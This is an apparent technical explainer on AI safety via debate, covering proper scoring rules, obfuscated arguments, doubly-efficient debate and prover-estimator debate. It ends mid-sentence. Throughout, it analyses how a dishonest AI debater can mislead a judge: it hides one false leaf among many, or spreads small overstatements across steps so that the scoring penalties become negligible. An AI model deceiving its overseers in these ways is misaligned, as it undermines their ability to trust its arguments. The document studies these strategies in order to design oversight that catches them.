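The same problem arises in any contest with a single prize. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, describe two forecasters, one who believes an event is 80% likely and one who believes it is 90% likely. If both are honest, the first wins only when the event does not happen, which she expects 20% of the time. If she overstates her belief as 95%, she wins whenever the event happens, which she expects 80% of the time.

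The temptation remains even when a contest has many events. In 2017 the competition platform Kaggle asked participants to forecast the games of a college basketball tournament. The winner, Andrew Landgraf, later explained that he had modeled his competitors' likely entries as well as the games. He then searched for the entry with the best chance of a top-five finish, which earned a prize.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that a contest must pick its winner partly at random to give forecasters a strict incentive to be honest. Without randomness, the winner can depend on the outcomes in only finitely many ways, but a forecaster can state infinitely many probabilities. Some different probabilities must therefore lead to the same results, and a forecaster who believes one of them has no reason to state it rather than the others.

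One repair is to pay every forecaster their score. If there must be a single prize, the organizers can instead hold a lottery in which better scores bring better odds. With two forecasters, Witkowski and colleagues set the chance of winning at

1/2 + 1/2 × (own score − opponent's score)

where the score is 1 minus the Brier score. In their example, the forecaster who believes 80% now expects to win 50.5% of the time if she says so, but 49.4% of the time if she says 95%.

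The lottery makes honesty the best strategy, but it barely favors the better forecaster. In the debate over the 98% claim, the honest debater would win 50.02% of the time. This edge would equal its standard error only after about 6 million independent lotteries. If each debater received the Brier score itself as a reward, about 200 independent claims would be enough. Organizers of human contests may want one large prize because it attracts publicity and is simple to pay. Neither reason applies to AI training, so using the score directly as the reward is the better fix for debate.

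Witkowski and colleagues also propose holding a separate lottery for each event and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of independent events grows, the chance that this method picks the most accurate forecaster approaches 100%. But it guarantees that honesty is the best strategy only if learning about one event would not change a forecaster's beliefs about the others. The subclaims in a debate often violate this condition, as the problem of dependent answers shows.

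### The two rules near certainty

De Finetti's tickets help explain how the Brier and log scores differ. Suppose tickets that each pay $1 if a claim is true are on sale at every price from $0 to $1, and a debater must buy all those priced below the probability they state. A debater who thinks the claim is 98% likely to be true expects to profit on every ticket priced below 98 cents. If they state 99.99%, they must also buy the tickets priced between 98 and 99.99 cents, and they expect to lose money on each of those.

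If the same number of tickets is available at every price, the debater's total profit is half of x − (s − x)². The debater cannot change x, so it maximizes profit by minimizing (s − x)², the Brier score. The log score corresponds to making the number of tickets at price c proportional to 1/(c(1 − c)), which puts about 25 times as many tickets near 99 cents as near 50 cents. Gneiting and Raftery use weights of this kind to describe proper scoring rules for yes-or-no events.

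The log score is far more sensitive than the Brier score to exaggeration near certainty. Under the Brier score, a debater who believes 98% but states 99.99% raises their expected penalty by 0.0004, the same as one who believes 50% but states 52%. Under the log score, the first exaggeration raises the expected penalty about a hundred times as much as the second.

The choice of scoring rule can change which of two inaccurate debaters does better. Suppose the correct probability is 98%, and one debater says 90% while the other says 99.99%. Compared with stating 98%, the 90% answer adds 0.0064 to the average Brier penalty, and the 99.99% answer adds 0.0004. Under the log score, the same answers add 0.051 and 0.086 nats, respectively. Both rules make honesty the best strategy, but the log score better deters a debater from treating 98% as practically certain.

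The drawback of the log score is that it has no lower limit. A debater who assigns 100% to a false claim scores minus infinity, while the worst possible Brier score is 1. One such mistake would outweigh any number of good forecasts in a training average. The lack of a limit also rules out the log score for the lotteries, because a chance of winning has to stay between 0 and 1.

Capping the penalty makes the rule improper, because a debater can then expect a better score by overstating its confidence. If the worst possible log score is −5, a debater who believes 99% expects a score of −0.056 for saying so and −0.050 for saying 100%. Limiting the probabilities debaters can state, for example to between 0.01% and 99.99%, is safer. Debaters whose beliefs fall within that range still do best by being honest, and those with more extreme beliefs do best by stating the nearest limit. However, the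 judge can no longer distinguish a 99.99% belief from a 99.9999% belief, which matters when an argument has a million leaves.

### What can serve as the outcome

All of these rules score a forecast by comparing it with the outcome. A weather forecaster learns the outcome the next day, but the judge in a debate cannot check the top claim.

The judge can assess a leaf, so the verdict on that leaf can serve as the outcome. The score then rewards debaters for predicting the verdict, which may differ from the truth. If the judge mistakenly rejects 3% of true leaves of a certain kind, a debater who is certain that such a leaf is true should still say 97%. With the log score, a debater who said 99.99% would lose 9.2 nats each time the judge made this mistake. The rule's sensitivity near certainty is therefore useful only if judges are very reliable.

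Claims above the leaves can be scored against a later estimate instead of the outcome. Brown-Cohen and colleagues do this in prover-estimator debate to reward one debater, the prover, for finding a mismatch between the other debater's estimates in different rounds. Suppose the other debater, the estimator, gives a claim a probability of 90%, then gives its subclaims a joint distribution that implies only 70%. The protocol randomly draws one combination of true and false subclaims from that distribution and checks whether the combination would make the larger claim true, which it does 70% of the time. If the prover has said that 90% was too high, the prover gains 0.2 on average, before any weighting for the round.

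This comparison doesn't require knowing whether the claim is true, so the protocol can repeat it at every level. But an estimator can be consistently wrong, and outside evidence enters only in the last round, when a human's judgment of a leaf replaces the estimator's probabilities.

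## Whether scoring catches many small errors

When a debate over an obfuscated argument reaches a leaf, the judge will almost always rule it true, whichever debater is honest. Whether the score can still distinguish the honest debater from the dishonest one depends on what the debaters state, which scoring rule applies, and how many leaves the judge checks.

### One false leaf among 1,024

After ten levels of the logical recipe that Barnes and Christiano described, the argument for the false claim F has 1,024 leaves, exactly one of which is false. The honest debater knows that F is false but doesn't know which leaf is, so their best estimate for each leaf is 1,023/1,024, or about 99.9%. The dishonest debater can give every leaf the same probability. Both are perfectly calibrated on the leaves, because 1,023 of the 1,024 are true. They disagree only about F, which the judge cannot check. The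 honest debater gives F 0%, and the dishonest debater gives it, say, 90%.

Both lists also pass a coherence check that uses only the link the argument relies on, that F is true if all the leaves are. The doubts about the leaves add up to 1, so the bounds on a conjunction allow almost any probability that all the leaves are true. The dishonest debater could explain the numbers by claiming a 90% chance of no error and a 10% chance that about ten leaves are false together.

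The two debaters agree on the probability of each leaf, so they receive the same score whichever leaf the judge checks. This is true under every scoring rule, even if the judge scores all 1,024 leaves one at a time. Checking every leaf would reveal the error, but the scores would not help find it.

A more demanding coherence check helps a little more. Each division in the recipe leaves at most one of the two new claims false, so at most one of the 1,024 leaves can be false, and the doubts about the leaves must add up to exactly the chance that the argument contains an error. If the honest debater demonstrates this, an opponent who gives the whole argument 90% has only ten percentage points of doubt to spread over the leaves. The opponent must then give each leaf 99.99% instead of 99.9%, and the judge can score that difference. This guarantee is rarely available for arguments in ordinary language,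 because several steps can be wrong at once.

### What it costs to claim 90%

A joint distribution makes the disagreement explicit. The honest debater gives probability 1/1,024 to each case in which a single leaf is false, and 0 to all leaves being true. Suppose the dishonest debater gives 0.9 to all leaves being true and spreads the other 0.1 evenly over the single-false-leaf cases. If the judge checks every leaf and finds exactly one false, the honest debater will have given that outcome ten times as much probability as the dishonest debater, so their log scores will differ by ln 10, or about 2.3 nats.

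The debaters can convey the same beliefs by stating the probability of each leaf given the verdicts on the leaves before it. The log score has a chain rule for such reports:

ln P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = ln P(x₁) + ln P(x₂ | x₁) + … + ln P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The scores for the separate leaves therefore add up to the score for the joint distribution, in whatever order the judge takes the leaves. The dishonest debater loses 2.3 nats over the whole sequence, or only about 0.002 nats per leaf.

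The dishonest debater gains a little on each true leaf, then loses more than the accumulated lead on the false one. Suppose the judge goes through the leaves in order and finds the first 512 true. The honest debater gave this a probability of 50% and the dishonest debater gave it 95%, so the dishonest debater leads by ln 1.9, or 0.64 nats. Suppose the next leaf is the false one. Given the verdicts so far, the honest debater put the chance of this at 1 in 512 and the dishonest debater put it at 1 in 9,728. The honest debater therefore gains ln 19, or 2.94 nats, on the dishonest debater and finishes 2.3 nats ahead.

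The table shows what happens if the judge stops early. The false leaf is equally likely to be anywhere in the order.

| Leaves checked | Chance of finding the false leaf | Dishonest debater's lead if it stays hidden (nats) | Honest debater's average lead (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.0009 | 0.0014 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.009 | 0.014 |
| 100 | 9.8% | 0.093 | 0.141 |
| 512 | 50% | 0.642 | 0.830 |
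| 1,024 | 100% | – | 2.303 |

Under a proper scoring rule, the honest debater always scores higher on average. But when a debate ends at one leaf, the dishonest debater scores higher 1,023 times out of 1,024. The honest debater's average lead would equal its standard error only after about 2,800 independent debates. A judge could find the error in at most 1,024 checks by checking the leaves of one such argument, so scoring doesn't reduce the number of checks.

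The incentive to be honest is about a thousandth of a nat per debate. Training involves many debates, so a long enough run could in principle respond to an incentive this small. But a slight bias in the judge's verdicts, or any small reward for sounding confident, could easily outweigh it.

### Dividing an argument more finely

The Brier score is even weaker against this kind of overclaiming. Suppose an argument has 100 independent steps, each 99% likely to be true, and a debater states 100% for all of them. This raises the expected Brier penalty by only 0.01², or 0.0001, for each step the judge scores, but it raises the implied probability of the whole argument from 37% to 100%. If the judge could score the whole argument directly, the overstatement would raise the expected penalty by 0.63², or about 0.40, which is roughly 4,000 times the increase for one step.

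Overstating the probability of each of n steps by ε can raise the probability of the conclusion by as much as nε, while the Brier penalties add up to nε². A debater who needs a total shift of S can set ε to S/n, and the penalties then total S²/n. The total penalty for misleading the judge by a given amount therefore shrinks as the argument gets longer, even if the judge scores every step.

The log score does not have this weakness, because its penalty near certainty depends on the ratio between the two debaters' doubts. The next table compares the rules for arguments with exactly one false leaf. The honest debater spreads a total doubt of 1 evenly over the leaves, the dishonest debater spreads a total doubt of 0.1, and the judge scores the marginal probabilities. The figures are the dishonest debater's average loss relative to the honest one.

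| Leaves | Log score, one leaf | Log score, all leaves | Brier score, one leaf | Brier score, all leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.044 | 1.42 | 0.0008 | 0.025 |
| 1,024 | 0.0014 | 1.40 | 0.0000008 | 0.0008 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.0000013 | 1.40 | 0.0000000000007 | 0.0000008 |

With the log score, the total loss stays near 1.4 nats however long the argument is. It is less than 2.3 nats because marginal probabilities leave out the fact that exactly one leaf is false. But a debate reaches only one leaf, and the loss on one leaf is inversely proportional to the number of leaves. After twenty levels, it is about a millionth of a nat.

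### Judges who make mistakes

All these figures assume that the judge is never wrong. In Barnes and Christiano's physics debates, the two sides' probabilities for a leaf were never further apart than about 100% and 96%, and the judge often needed at least 99% confidence to favor the honest side.

Simple arithmetic gives a similar threshold. Suppose an honest debater assigns a leaf claim a 99.9% probability of being true and a dishonest objector assigns it 96%. The judge will expect the honest debater to get the better log score only if the judge is more than about 98.9% sure that the claim is true. A judge who is 97% sure largely agrees with the honest debater but would still expect the objector to score better. The objector doesn't need a bigger disagreement than this, because an argument with about 30 independent claims at 96% each has only a 29% chance of being free of errors.

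People who don't know physics will seldom be 99% sure of a physics claim after a few minutes. Barnes and Christiano first recruited judges through Positly, an online service for finding study participants, and got poor verdicts, partly because the judges were not paying attention. They then added a screening test that admitted only people who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly. To keep the debates hard for the judges, the test also excluded anyone who solved all the easy physics problems.

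Suppose that a judge gives the wrong verdict on 1% of leaves, whether the leaf is true or false. In the argument with 1,024 leaves, a "false" verdict is about ten times as likely to be a mistake as to identify the real error. If the debaters allow for this, the honest one will give a "false" verdict a probability of 1.10% and the dishonest one 1.01%, instead of the 0.10% and 0.01% they would give with a perfect judge. The honest debater's average lead on a leaf falls from 0.0014 nats to about 0.00004, and the number of debates needed for the lead to equal its standard error rises from 2,800 to about 57,000.

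A judge could also pool leaves from many debates and test each debater's calibration. But according to *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020), detecting a miscalibration of 2% takes more than 10,000 samples, and with fewer than 500 samples only errors above 10% are reliably detectable. *Testing Calibration in Nearly-Linear Time* (2024) gives a general rate of about 1/ε² data points for an error of size ε, and more under some other measures of calibration. At that rate, detecting the gap of 0.09 percentage points between 99.9% and 99.99% would take more than a million data points. Forecasts near certainty are easier to compare because their outcomes vary less, which explains why 2,800 debates were enough for the log score to show an advantage.

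*T-Cal* (2022) shows that no finite sample can reveal miscalibration if a forecaster can switch between overconfidence and underconfidence at stated probabilities that are arbitrarily close together, because the errors cancel in any group of similar forecasts. They don't cancel under a proper score, where every misstated probability adds to the expected penalty. Neither calibration tests nor proper scores help when both debaters say 99.9% for every leaf, because then both are calibrated.

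Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if a random search would probably find any flaw in it. They believed that many important decisions could not be justified by such arguments.

### A stated probability for every step

One alternative is for a debater to write out the whole argument in advance so that the opponent can search it for an error. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) presents a protocol of this kind and proves conditions under which it succeeds. "Doubly efficient" means that both the honest debater and the judge need only limited computation.

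In the simplest version, one debater writes out every step of a computation, the opponent points to a step that is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Debate is efficient with your time* that if the computation consists of s elementary operations, each with two yes-or-no inputs, the judge has to read only log₂ s + 3 bits. These bits give the location of the disputed operation, its claimed result and its two inputs. For a million operations, the judge reads about 23 bits, although the debater must write down a million results.

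This works when each step is simply right or wrong, but people often disagree about matters of judgment. The 2024 protocol therefore treats a human judgment as the answer of a randomly chosen person, so each question has some probability of getting a "yes". One debater claims that a procedure built from such questions will output "yes" at least two thirds of the time. If the claim is false, the procedure does so less than one third of the time. The debate then goes through the procedure one step at a time:

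1. The first debater states the probability that the step gives "yes", given the earlier results it depends on.
2. Each debater supplies a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the two numbers and drop any whole part. The step's result is "yes" if the remainder is no greater than the stated probability.
3. The opponent may dispute the stated probability. The judge then samples answers to that step many times, and the first debater loses if the share of "yes" answers is too far from the stated probability.
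4. If the opponent disputes nothing, the result of the last step decides the debate.

The remainder in the second step is uniformly random as long as at least one of the two numbers is, so a dishonest debater cannot influence the results through its choice of number. To keep the numbers independent, each debater gets its opponent's number from a separate copy of the opponent, a form of cross-examination.

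The paper's example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn. The plan excludes any study with a clear methodological flaw, and the first debater states a 75% chance that a person would find such a flaw in a particular study. If the opponent disputes this, human raters judge the study. The first debater wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 75%.

This protocol relies on an opponent who has read the whole argument and can direct the judge to its worst step, rather than on a judge who samples leaves at random. It still needs some protection against a debater who misstates every step by an amount too small to dispute.

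### The Lipschitz condition

That protection is a restriction on the procedure. Let O be the source of human answers, and let O′ be another source whose probabilities are slightly different. A procedure M is K-Lipschitz at O if, for every O′ and every input,

|P(M says "yes" using O) − P(M says "yes" using O′)| < K × (largest difference between O and O′ on any question)

Under the condition, if a debater shifts the probability of every answer by at most ε, the probability of the final answer shifts by less than Kε. Without the condition, a thousand such shifts could add up to 1,000ε.

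A procedure that asks one randomly chosen member of a population has a K of about 1, because its chance of getting a "yes" is the average of the members' chances of saying "yes". If every member becomes one percentage point more likely to say "yes", the procedure's chance of getting a "yes" also rises by one percentage point. The 2024 paper contrasts averages with the XOR of the answers, which records whether the number of "yes" answers is odd. Changing a single answer reverses the XOR, however large the population.

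The claim that all 1,024 leaves are true is also fragile. If the leaves are independent, lowering the probability of each from 100% to 99.9% lowers the chance that all are true from 100% to 36%. A shift of 0.1 percentage points in each leaf therefore shifts the overall claim by 64 points, so K must be more than 640. As the shift in each leaf gets smaller, the ratio of the overall shift to the leaf shift approaches 1,024. In the worst case, K grows in proportion to the number of steps.

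The protocol sets the required accuracy of the stated probabilities at 1/d, where d is 150K, rounded up. If every stated probability is within 1/d of the correct one, the error in the final answer's probability is less than K/d, which is at most 1/150. A true claim then keeps a probability of nearly two thirds. The proof allows for sampling errors and guarantees that the honest debater wins at least 60% of the time. Repeating the debate about 130 times and taking the majority result would raise this to about 99%.

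To enforce that accuracy, the judge takes 192d² ln 100 samples of a disputed step and rejects the stated probability if it differs from the sample average by 1/(4d) or more. For K = 1:

- d = 150
- Tolerance: 1/(4 × 150) = 1/600, or about 0.17 percentage points
- Samples: 192 × 150² × 4.605 ≈ 19.9 million

In the caffeine example, the share of raters who see a flaw would have to be between about 74.8% and 75.2%. An estimate of that share from a panel of 100 raters would have a standard error of more than four percentage points.

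The proof uses loose bounds, so the protocol needs fewer than 19.9 million samples. The proof requires the sample average to be within 1/1,200 of the true probability 98% of the time, which takes about 1.9 million samples by a normal approximation. Collecting that many human judgments on one step of one debate is impractical. *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization* contains a version of the correctness proof, with somewhat different constants, in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. This is good evidence that the theorem is right.

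The number of samples the judge needs also grows with the square of K, from about 2 billion for K = 10 to about 21 trillion for K = 1,024, where the tolerance is 1 in 614,400. The protocol saves the judge a worthwhile amount of work only if K grows more slowly than the square root of the number of steps. It can stop many small errors from adding up in an argument that depends only weakly on each answer, but not in a long chain where every step must be correct.

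Repeated sampling also measures only how often people disagree about a question. It doesn't measure the uncertainty in an obfuscated argument, where each leaf is already true or false but the debaters don't know which. An honest opponent who thinks every leaf is 99.9% likely to be true has no reason to dispute one rather than another. The theorem excludes this situation by assuming that the debaters can accurately predict human answers to every step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption may overestimate what AI systems can do. They also leave open what happens when people are consistently wrong about some questions, which more samples would not fix.

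### The price of writing everything out

Obfuscation fails here because debaters must write out the whole argument. To show that RSA-2048 has no factors, a dishonest debater would have to write out a check of about 10^308 possible divisors, up to the number's square root. The debater cannot finish, so there is no argument to judge. An honest debater who says that the number is composite can write out the primality test and the proof that it works.

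The same requirement excludes any true argument that is too long to write out. In their 2025 paper on prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this "a significant sacrifice". In their example, an AI system that writes software would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. In a recursive debate, it would explain only the part the opponent questioned.

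*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a follow-up to the 2024 paper, considers how long a full argument might be. An AI system may answer a question in a few steps by using shortcuts it learned from its training data, but justifying those shortcuts in steps a person can judge might take an argument about as long as the training data.

The post then describes a possible way to recover the savings, using two levels of debate. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps in the AI system's own terms, and each takes 1,000 steps to explain to a person. Writing everything out would take a million steps. With two levels, the first debater writes the short version, the opponent picks one step, and the first debater explains only that one, for a total of 2,000 steps. But if the short version contains steps that neither debater can assess, the first debater can hide a single error among them. The opponent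 would then have to expand all 1,000 steps to find it, so the savings disappear.

One possible remedy in the post is for the opponent to create a problem of the kind the argument depends on, with a solution the opponent already knows, and ask the first debater to solve it. For an argument about factors, the opponent could multiply two primes and ask for the factors of the product. A debater who fails has no good reason to be confident about the original intervals. The method works only if the opponent can construct suitable problems with known answers, and according to the post, it will likely succeed in some cases and fail in others.

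*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on what any such rule can achieve. Suppose that a claim is true if most of 99 published papers support it, and a debater says that 66 of them do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so the debater is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. An opponent who checks one of the 66 at random therefore has at least a one-in-four chance of finding an error. If the debater says instead that exactly 50 papers support the claim, a single error among them is enough to overturn it, and the opponent may have to check all 50 to find it.

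Li and colleagues describe this fragility with a number ρ. When the larger claim is false, the opponent can choose subclaims at random so that the chance of finding a false one is at least 1/ρ. In the example, ρ is 4 for the two-thirds majority and 50 for the bare majority. Over d levels, the chance of following false claims to a false leaf is at least 1/ρ^d.

They also prove that this is essentially the best possible result for any protocol that learns about human judgment only by asking questions. If even the best decomposition has fragility ρ at every level, finding a false subclaim d levels down takes on the order of ρ^d judgments, including those a debater predicts. When a claim needs both of its two subclaims to be true, ρ is 2, and ten levels give 2^10, or 1,024. For the two-thirds majority, ten levels would take about a million judgments, compared with about 10^20 leaves in the full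 tree. This limit also applies to protocols that score probabilities, so better scoring cannot make the false leaf much easier to find unless a less fragile decomposition exists.

The limit applies to finding the error, which the honest side does not have to do in prover-estimator debate. An estimator who suspects a hidden flaw can instead give lower probabilities to many subclaims.

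## Prover-estimator debate

It can be much easier to tell that an argument contains a flaw than to find it. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) gives the example of a programmer who puts all the code for a task into one giant function. A reviewer can be fairly sure that the function has bugs without being able to point to one, and the programmer probably doesn't know where they are either. This reviewer would usually lose in the recursive debates described so far.

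In prover-estimator debate, the prover answers the question, divides claims into subclaims and chooses which subclaim to examine next, while the estimator only states probabilities. If the prover thinks one of these probabilities is wrong, it must say whether it is too high or too low, and it gains only if it is right about the direction. A dishonest prover can still build an argument whose flaw nobody can find, but this no longer helps it, because the estimator can say that each step is probably true and that at least one is false. To gain, the prover would have to know where those probabilities are wrong.

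The rules below come from the July 2026 revision of the paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues. In the first version, from June 2025, the estimator could state the probability of each subclaim given the subclaims before it. In the revision, the estimator must give a joint distribution over all the subclaims of a claim.

### The protocol round by round

The protocol has two settings, the number of divisions d and the stability parameter ρ, which limits how much small errors about subclaims can change the probability of the larger claim. A debate then runs as follows:

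1. The prover answers the question "yes" or "no", and the estimator states the probability that "yes" is correct. The protocol draws "yes" or "no" at random with that probability. If the draw matches the prover's answer, the prover receives a prize of 1/ρ^(d+1).
2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right.
3. The prover divides the current claim into q subclaims. A rule fixed in advance determines whether the larger claim is true, given which subclaims are true.
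4. The estimator gives a joint distribution over the subclaims.
5. The protocol draws one combination of true and false subclaims from this distribution and applies the rule to it. The result settles the prover's bet from step 2.
6. The prover chooses one subclaim, which becomes the current claim. Its marginal probability in the joint distribution becomes the estimator's probability for it. The debate returns to step 2.
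7. After d divisions, the current claim is a leaf. The prover bets once more on the estimator's probability, and the judge's assessment of the leaf settles the bet.

Neither debater can influence the random draws. The prover must choose a direction in step 2 before it sees the new joint distribution. In the last round, a copy of the prover that has not seen the debate supplies the part of the argument that the judge will assess. Otherwise, the prover could adapt that part to the route the debate had taken, and different routes could lead to contradictory arguments.

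The reward for each bet is

ρ^(−k) × a × (x − p̂)

where p̂ is the estimator's probability for the current claim and x is the result, 1 for true and 0 for false. The prover's choice sets a, which is 1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right". The number k counts down from d at the first division to 1 at the last, and is 0 for the judge's assessment. The estimator receives the negative of the prover's total, so the game is zero-sum.

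Suppose the question is whether most of nine studies support a drug, with ρ = 4 and d = 2. The prover correctly answers "yes", but the estimator gives that answer a probability of only 20%. The prover says "too low" at every stage.

| Stage | Estimator's probability for the current claim | Result of the check | Weight | Prover's average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial answer | 20% for "most studies support the drug" | The draw is "yes" 20% of the time | 1/64 | 0.003 |
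| First division, into nine studies | 20% for the same claim | The joint distribution implies 30% | 1/16 | 0.006 |
| Second division, of the fourth study | 40% for "this study supports the drug" | The joint distribution implies 60% | 1/4 | 0.050 |
| Judge's assessment | 70% for "the study assigned patients at random" | The judge finds this true | 1 | 0.300 |

The prover's total averages about 0.36, most of it from the judge's assessment. The total varies from debate to debate because each joint distribution contributes only one random draw. At the first division, for example, the prover gains 0.05 in 30% of cases and loses 0.0125 in the other 70%.

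### Why the rewards grow by a factor of ρ

The weights are meant to stop an estimator from hiding a large error at the top of the tree inside small errors further down. Suppose again that ρ = 4 and d = 2, that the top claim is true, and that the estimator gives it 0%. To avoid a loss at the first division, the estimator must give the subclaims a joint distribution that also implies 0% for the top claim. Because ρ = 4, the error about a claim can be at most four times the largest error about its subclaims, so the estimator must be wrong by at least 25 percentage points about some subclaim. If it hides this error at the second division too, it must be wrong by at least 6.25 points about some leaf.

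An honest prover who knows the right answers will choose the subclaim with the largest error each time. The estimator's smallest possible loss depends on when it stops hiding the error:

| The estimator stops hiding the error at | Smallest error | Loss with growing weights | Loss if every weight were 1/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First division | 100 points | 1/16 | 1/16 |
| Second division | 25 points | 1/16 | 1/64 |
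| Judge's assessment | 6.25 points | 1/16 | 1/256 |

The estimator can deny the prover the initial prize of 1/64 by giving the true answer a probability of 0%. If the weights were equal, it could hide the error until the last stage, lose 1/256 and still gain overall. With growing weights, hiding the error for longer never reduces the loss, so the estimator loses at least 1/16 to gain 1/64.

The weights grow toward the end, so the prize for the initial answer has to be small. With ρ = 4 and ten divisions, the prize is 1/4^11, about a quarter of a millionth, while the last bet can win or lose almost a full point.

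### Bets on the direction of an error

These rewards do not form a proper scoring rule, because the estimator's best answer depends on what the prover does. If the prover always said "too high", the estimator would do best to state 0% for every claim, because its reward would rise as its stated probability fell.

The estimator has an incentive to be honest because the prover can take either side. In terms of de Finetti's tickets, the estimator names a price p̂, and the prover can buy or sell one ticket at that price. If both believe the claim has probability p, the prover expects to gain |p̂ − p| by choosing the better side. The estimator can reduce this gain to zero only by stating p.

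This penalizes small exaggerations more than the Brier score does. An estimator who says 99.99% instead of 98% raises its expected Brier penalty by 0.0004, but loses 0.0199 on average, about 50 times as much, to a prover who says "too high". However, the estimator loses nothing on average if the prover cannot tell which side of the bet to take, while the Brier penalty applies even if no one notices the exaggeration.

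*Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) considers a bettor who sees only the stated probabilities for many claims and can bet up to one ticket on either side of each claim. The bettor's best average gain equals the expected calibration error, a standard measure of calibration. This error is the average gap between each stated probability and the share of claims given that probability that turn out true. For example, if an estimator gives 90% to many claims and only 80% of them are true, the bettor can gain 0.10 per claim by betting against each one.

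The prover sees the claims as well as the probabilities, so it can profit from errors that cancel out on average. Suppose an estimator gives 90% to every claim in a set that is half algebra and half geometry. All the algebra claims are true, but only 80% of the geometry claims are. The estimator is perfectly calibrated overall, but the prover gains 0.10 per claim by saying "too low" about algebra and "too high" about geometry. To prevent this, the estimator has to be calibrated within every group of claims that the prover can recognize.

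### Ten subclaims with one false

The earlier dishonest argument that a composite number is prime can be split into ten subclaims, one for each range of possible factors. Exactly one subclaim is false, and neither debater can tell which. The estimator has run a primality test, so it gives "the number is prime" a probability of 0%.

The estimator's best guess for each subclaim is 90%. Suppose that the judge can assess the subclaims directly, so that the prover's next bet is its last. Whichever subclaim it picks, the chance that the judge will find it true is 90%. If the prover says "too low", it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 once, so its average gain is

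0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

Saying "too high" reverses the signs and also yields 0.

If the estimator overclaims and gives each subclaim 99%, the prover can say "too high". The prover then loses 0.01 nine times out of ten and gains 0.99 once, for an average gain of 0.09 before scaling by the round's weight. The estimator also loses on the top claim, to which it gave 0%. The probabilities it gives to each of the ten subclaims being false add up to only 10%, so its joint distribution must give at least 90% to all ten being true. The prover gains at least 0.9 before scaling by saying that 0% was too low.

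The 90% marginals are not enough to protect the estimator, because the joint distribution also matters:

| Joint distribution | Each subclaim | All ten true | Prover's gain from saying "too low" about the top claim, before scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats the ten as independent | 90% | 0.9^10 = 34.9% | 0.349 |
| Makes exactly one false, each equally likely | 90% | 0% | 0 |

An estimator that treats the subclaims as independent contradicts its own 0% for the top claim. The prover can exploit this without risk, since x − p̂ cannot be negative when p̂ is 0. The estimator avoids this loss by giving probability 10% to each of the ten cases in which exactly one subclaim is false.

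The same approach works if the argument continues. Suppose the prover chooses one of the ten ranges and divides it into ten smaller ones. The estimator can give a 90% chance that none of them contains a factor and a 1% chance to each of them being the only one that does. This matches the earlier 90%, and each smaller range now has a 99% chance of containing no factor. After three divisions, that chance is 99.9%. The prover can then gain 0.001 in 999 debates out of 1,000, but it loses 0.999 in the other one.

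The dishonest prover therefore earns nothing on average from its bets. It also gets none of the initial prize, because the estimator gave "prime" 0%. If it had answered "composite", it would have received the full prize of 1/ρ^(d+1). The judge still sees a true leaf in nearly every debate, but this matches the estimator's probabilities and doesn't count as a win for the prover.

### The soundness theorem

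Soundness extends this example to every strategy that a prover might use. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any fixed prover and any margin η above zero, some estimator limits the prover's average payoff to

(share of questions the prover answers correctly)/ρ^(d+1) + η

With ρ = 4 and d = 3, the initial prize is 1/256, or about 0.0039. A prover who answers 70% of the questions correctly can earn at most about 0.0027 plus the margin, and one who is always wrong can earn at most the margin. The bound holds even when the prover's decompositions are unstable or contain subclaims that nobody can settle. It covers yes-or-no questions whose correct answer, whether yes or no, has a proof that human judgments could verify.

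The required estimator has a size of at most a constant times

q × 2^(3q) × n × d²/η²

where n is the length of the question in bits. Size here means the number of elementary operations, and any of these operations can consult a copy of the prover.

Copies of the prover help the estimator because the prover may know more than it reveals. If the prover produced the composite number by multiplying two primes, it knows which range contains the factor, so it can choose that subclaim, say that 90% is too high, and gain 0.9. An estimator with a copy can find out which range the prover would choose and whether it would call the probability too high or too low, and then lower that probability in advance.

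A reader of the post by Brown-Cohen and Irving asked what happens if the prover knows where the flaw is and the estimator does not. Irving replied that the theory assumes both have the same heuristics, as similar models would. He thought a prover should be unable to hide things from a similar estimator that can see the prover's reasoning or context. If the prover is a stronger or very different model, the guarantee fails, because the prover could use arguments that the estimator cannot defend against. Brown-Cohen and Irving say the two sides need comparable computing power, but the estimator must also have access to what the prover knows.

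### Estimates that the prover cannot tell from the truth

The proof of soundness uses an idea that *Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) developed for algorithms that predict events in people's lives. In the paper's example, a medical board audits a program that predicts whether patients will survive for five years. The board receives patients' files with either their real outcomes or outcomes drawn at random from the program's probabilities. If the board cannot tell which it received, the observations give it no grounds to reject the program.

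The program can pass this test even if its probabilities are far from the truth. Suppose that half of the patients are certain to survive and the other half are certain to die, but no efficient method can tell the two groups apart. An efficient program can then do no better than give every patient a 50% chance of survival. Every probability is wrong by 50 percentage points, but the board cannot detect the error. Similarly, each of the ten ranges either contains a factor or does not, but the prover cannot gain by disputing a probability of 90%.

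In debate, the prover takes the place of the medical board. Each set of subclaims can be paired with either its true answers or answers drawn from the estimator's joint distribution. A test is a calculation that takes the question, the answers and the joint distribution, and outputs a number between −1 and 1. The estimator's probabilities are δ-indistinguishable from the truth if, for every test in a given family, replacing the drawn answers with the true ones changes the average result by less than δ. The family includes any short calculation that consults the prover a few times.

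Every reward in the protocol is a calculation of this kind, so indistinguishability limits the rewards in two steps:

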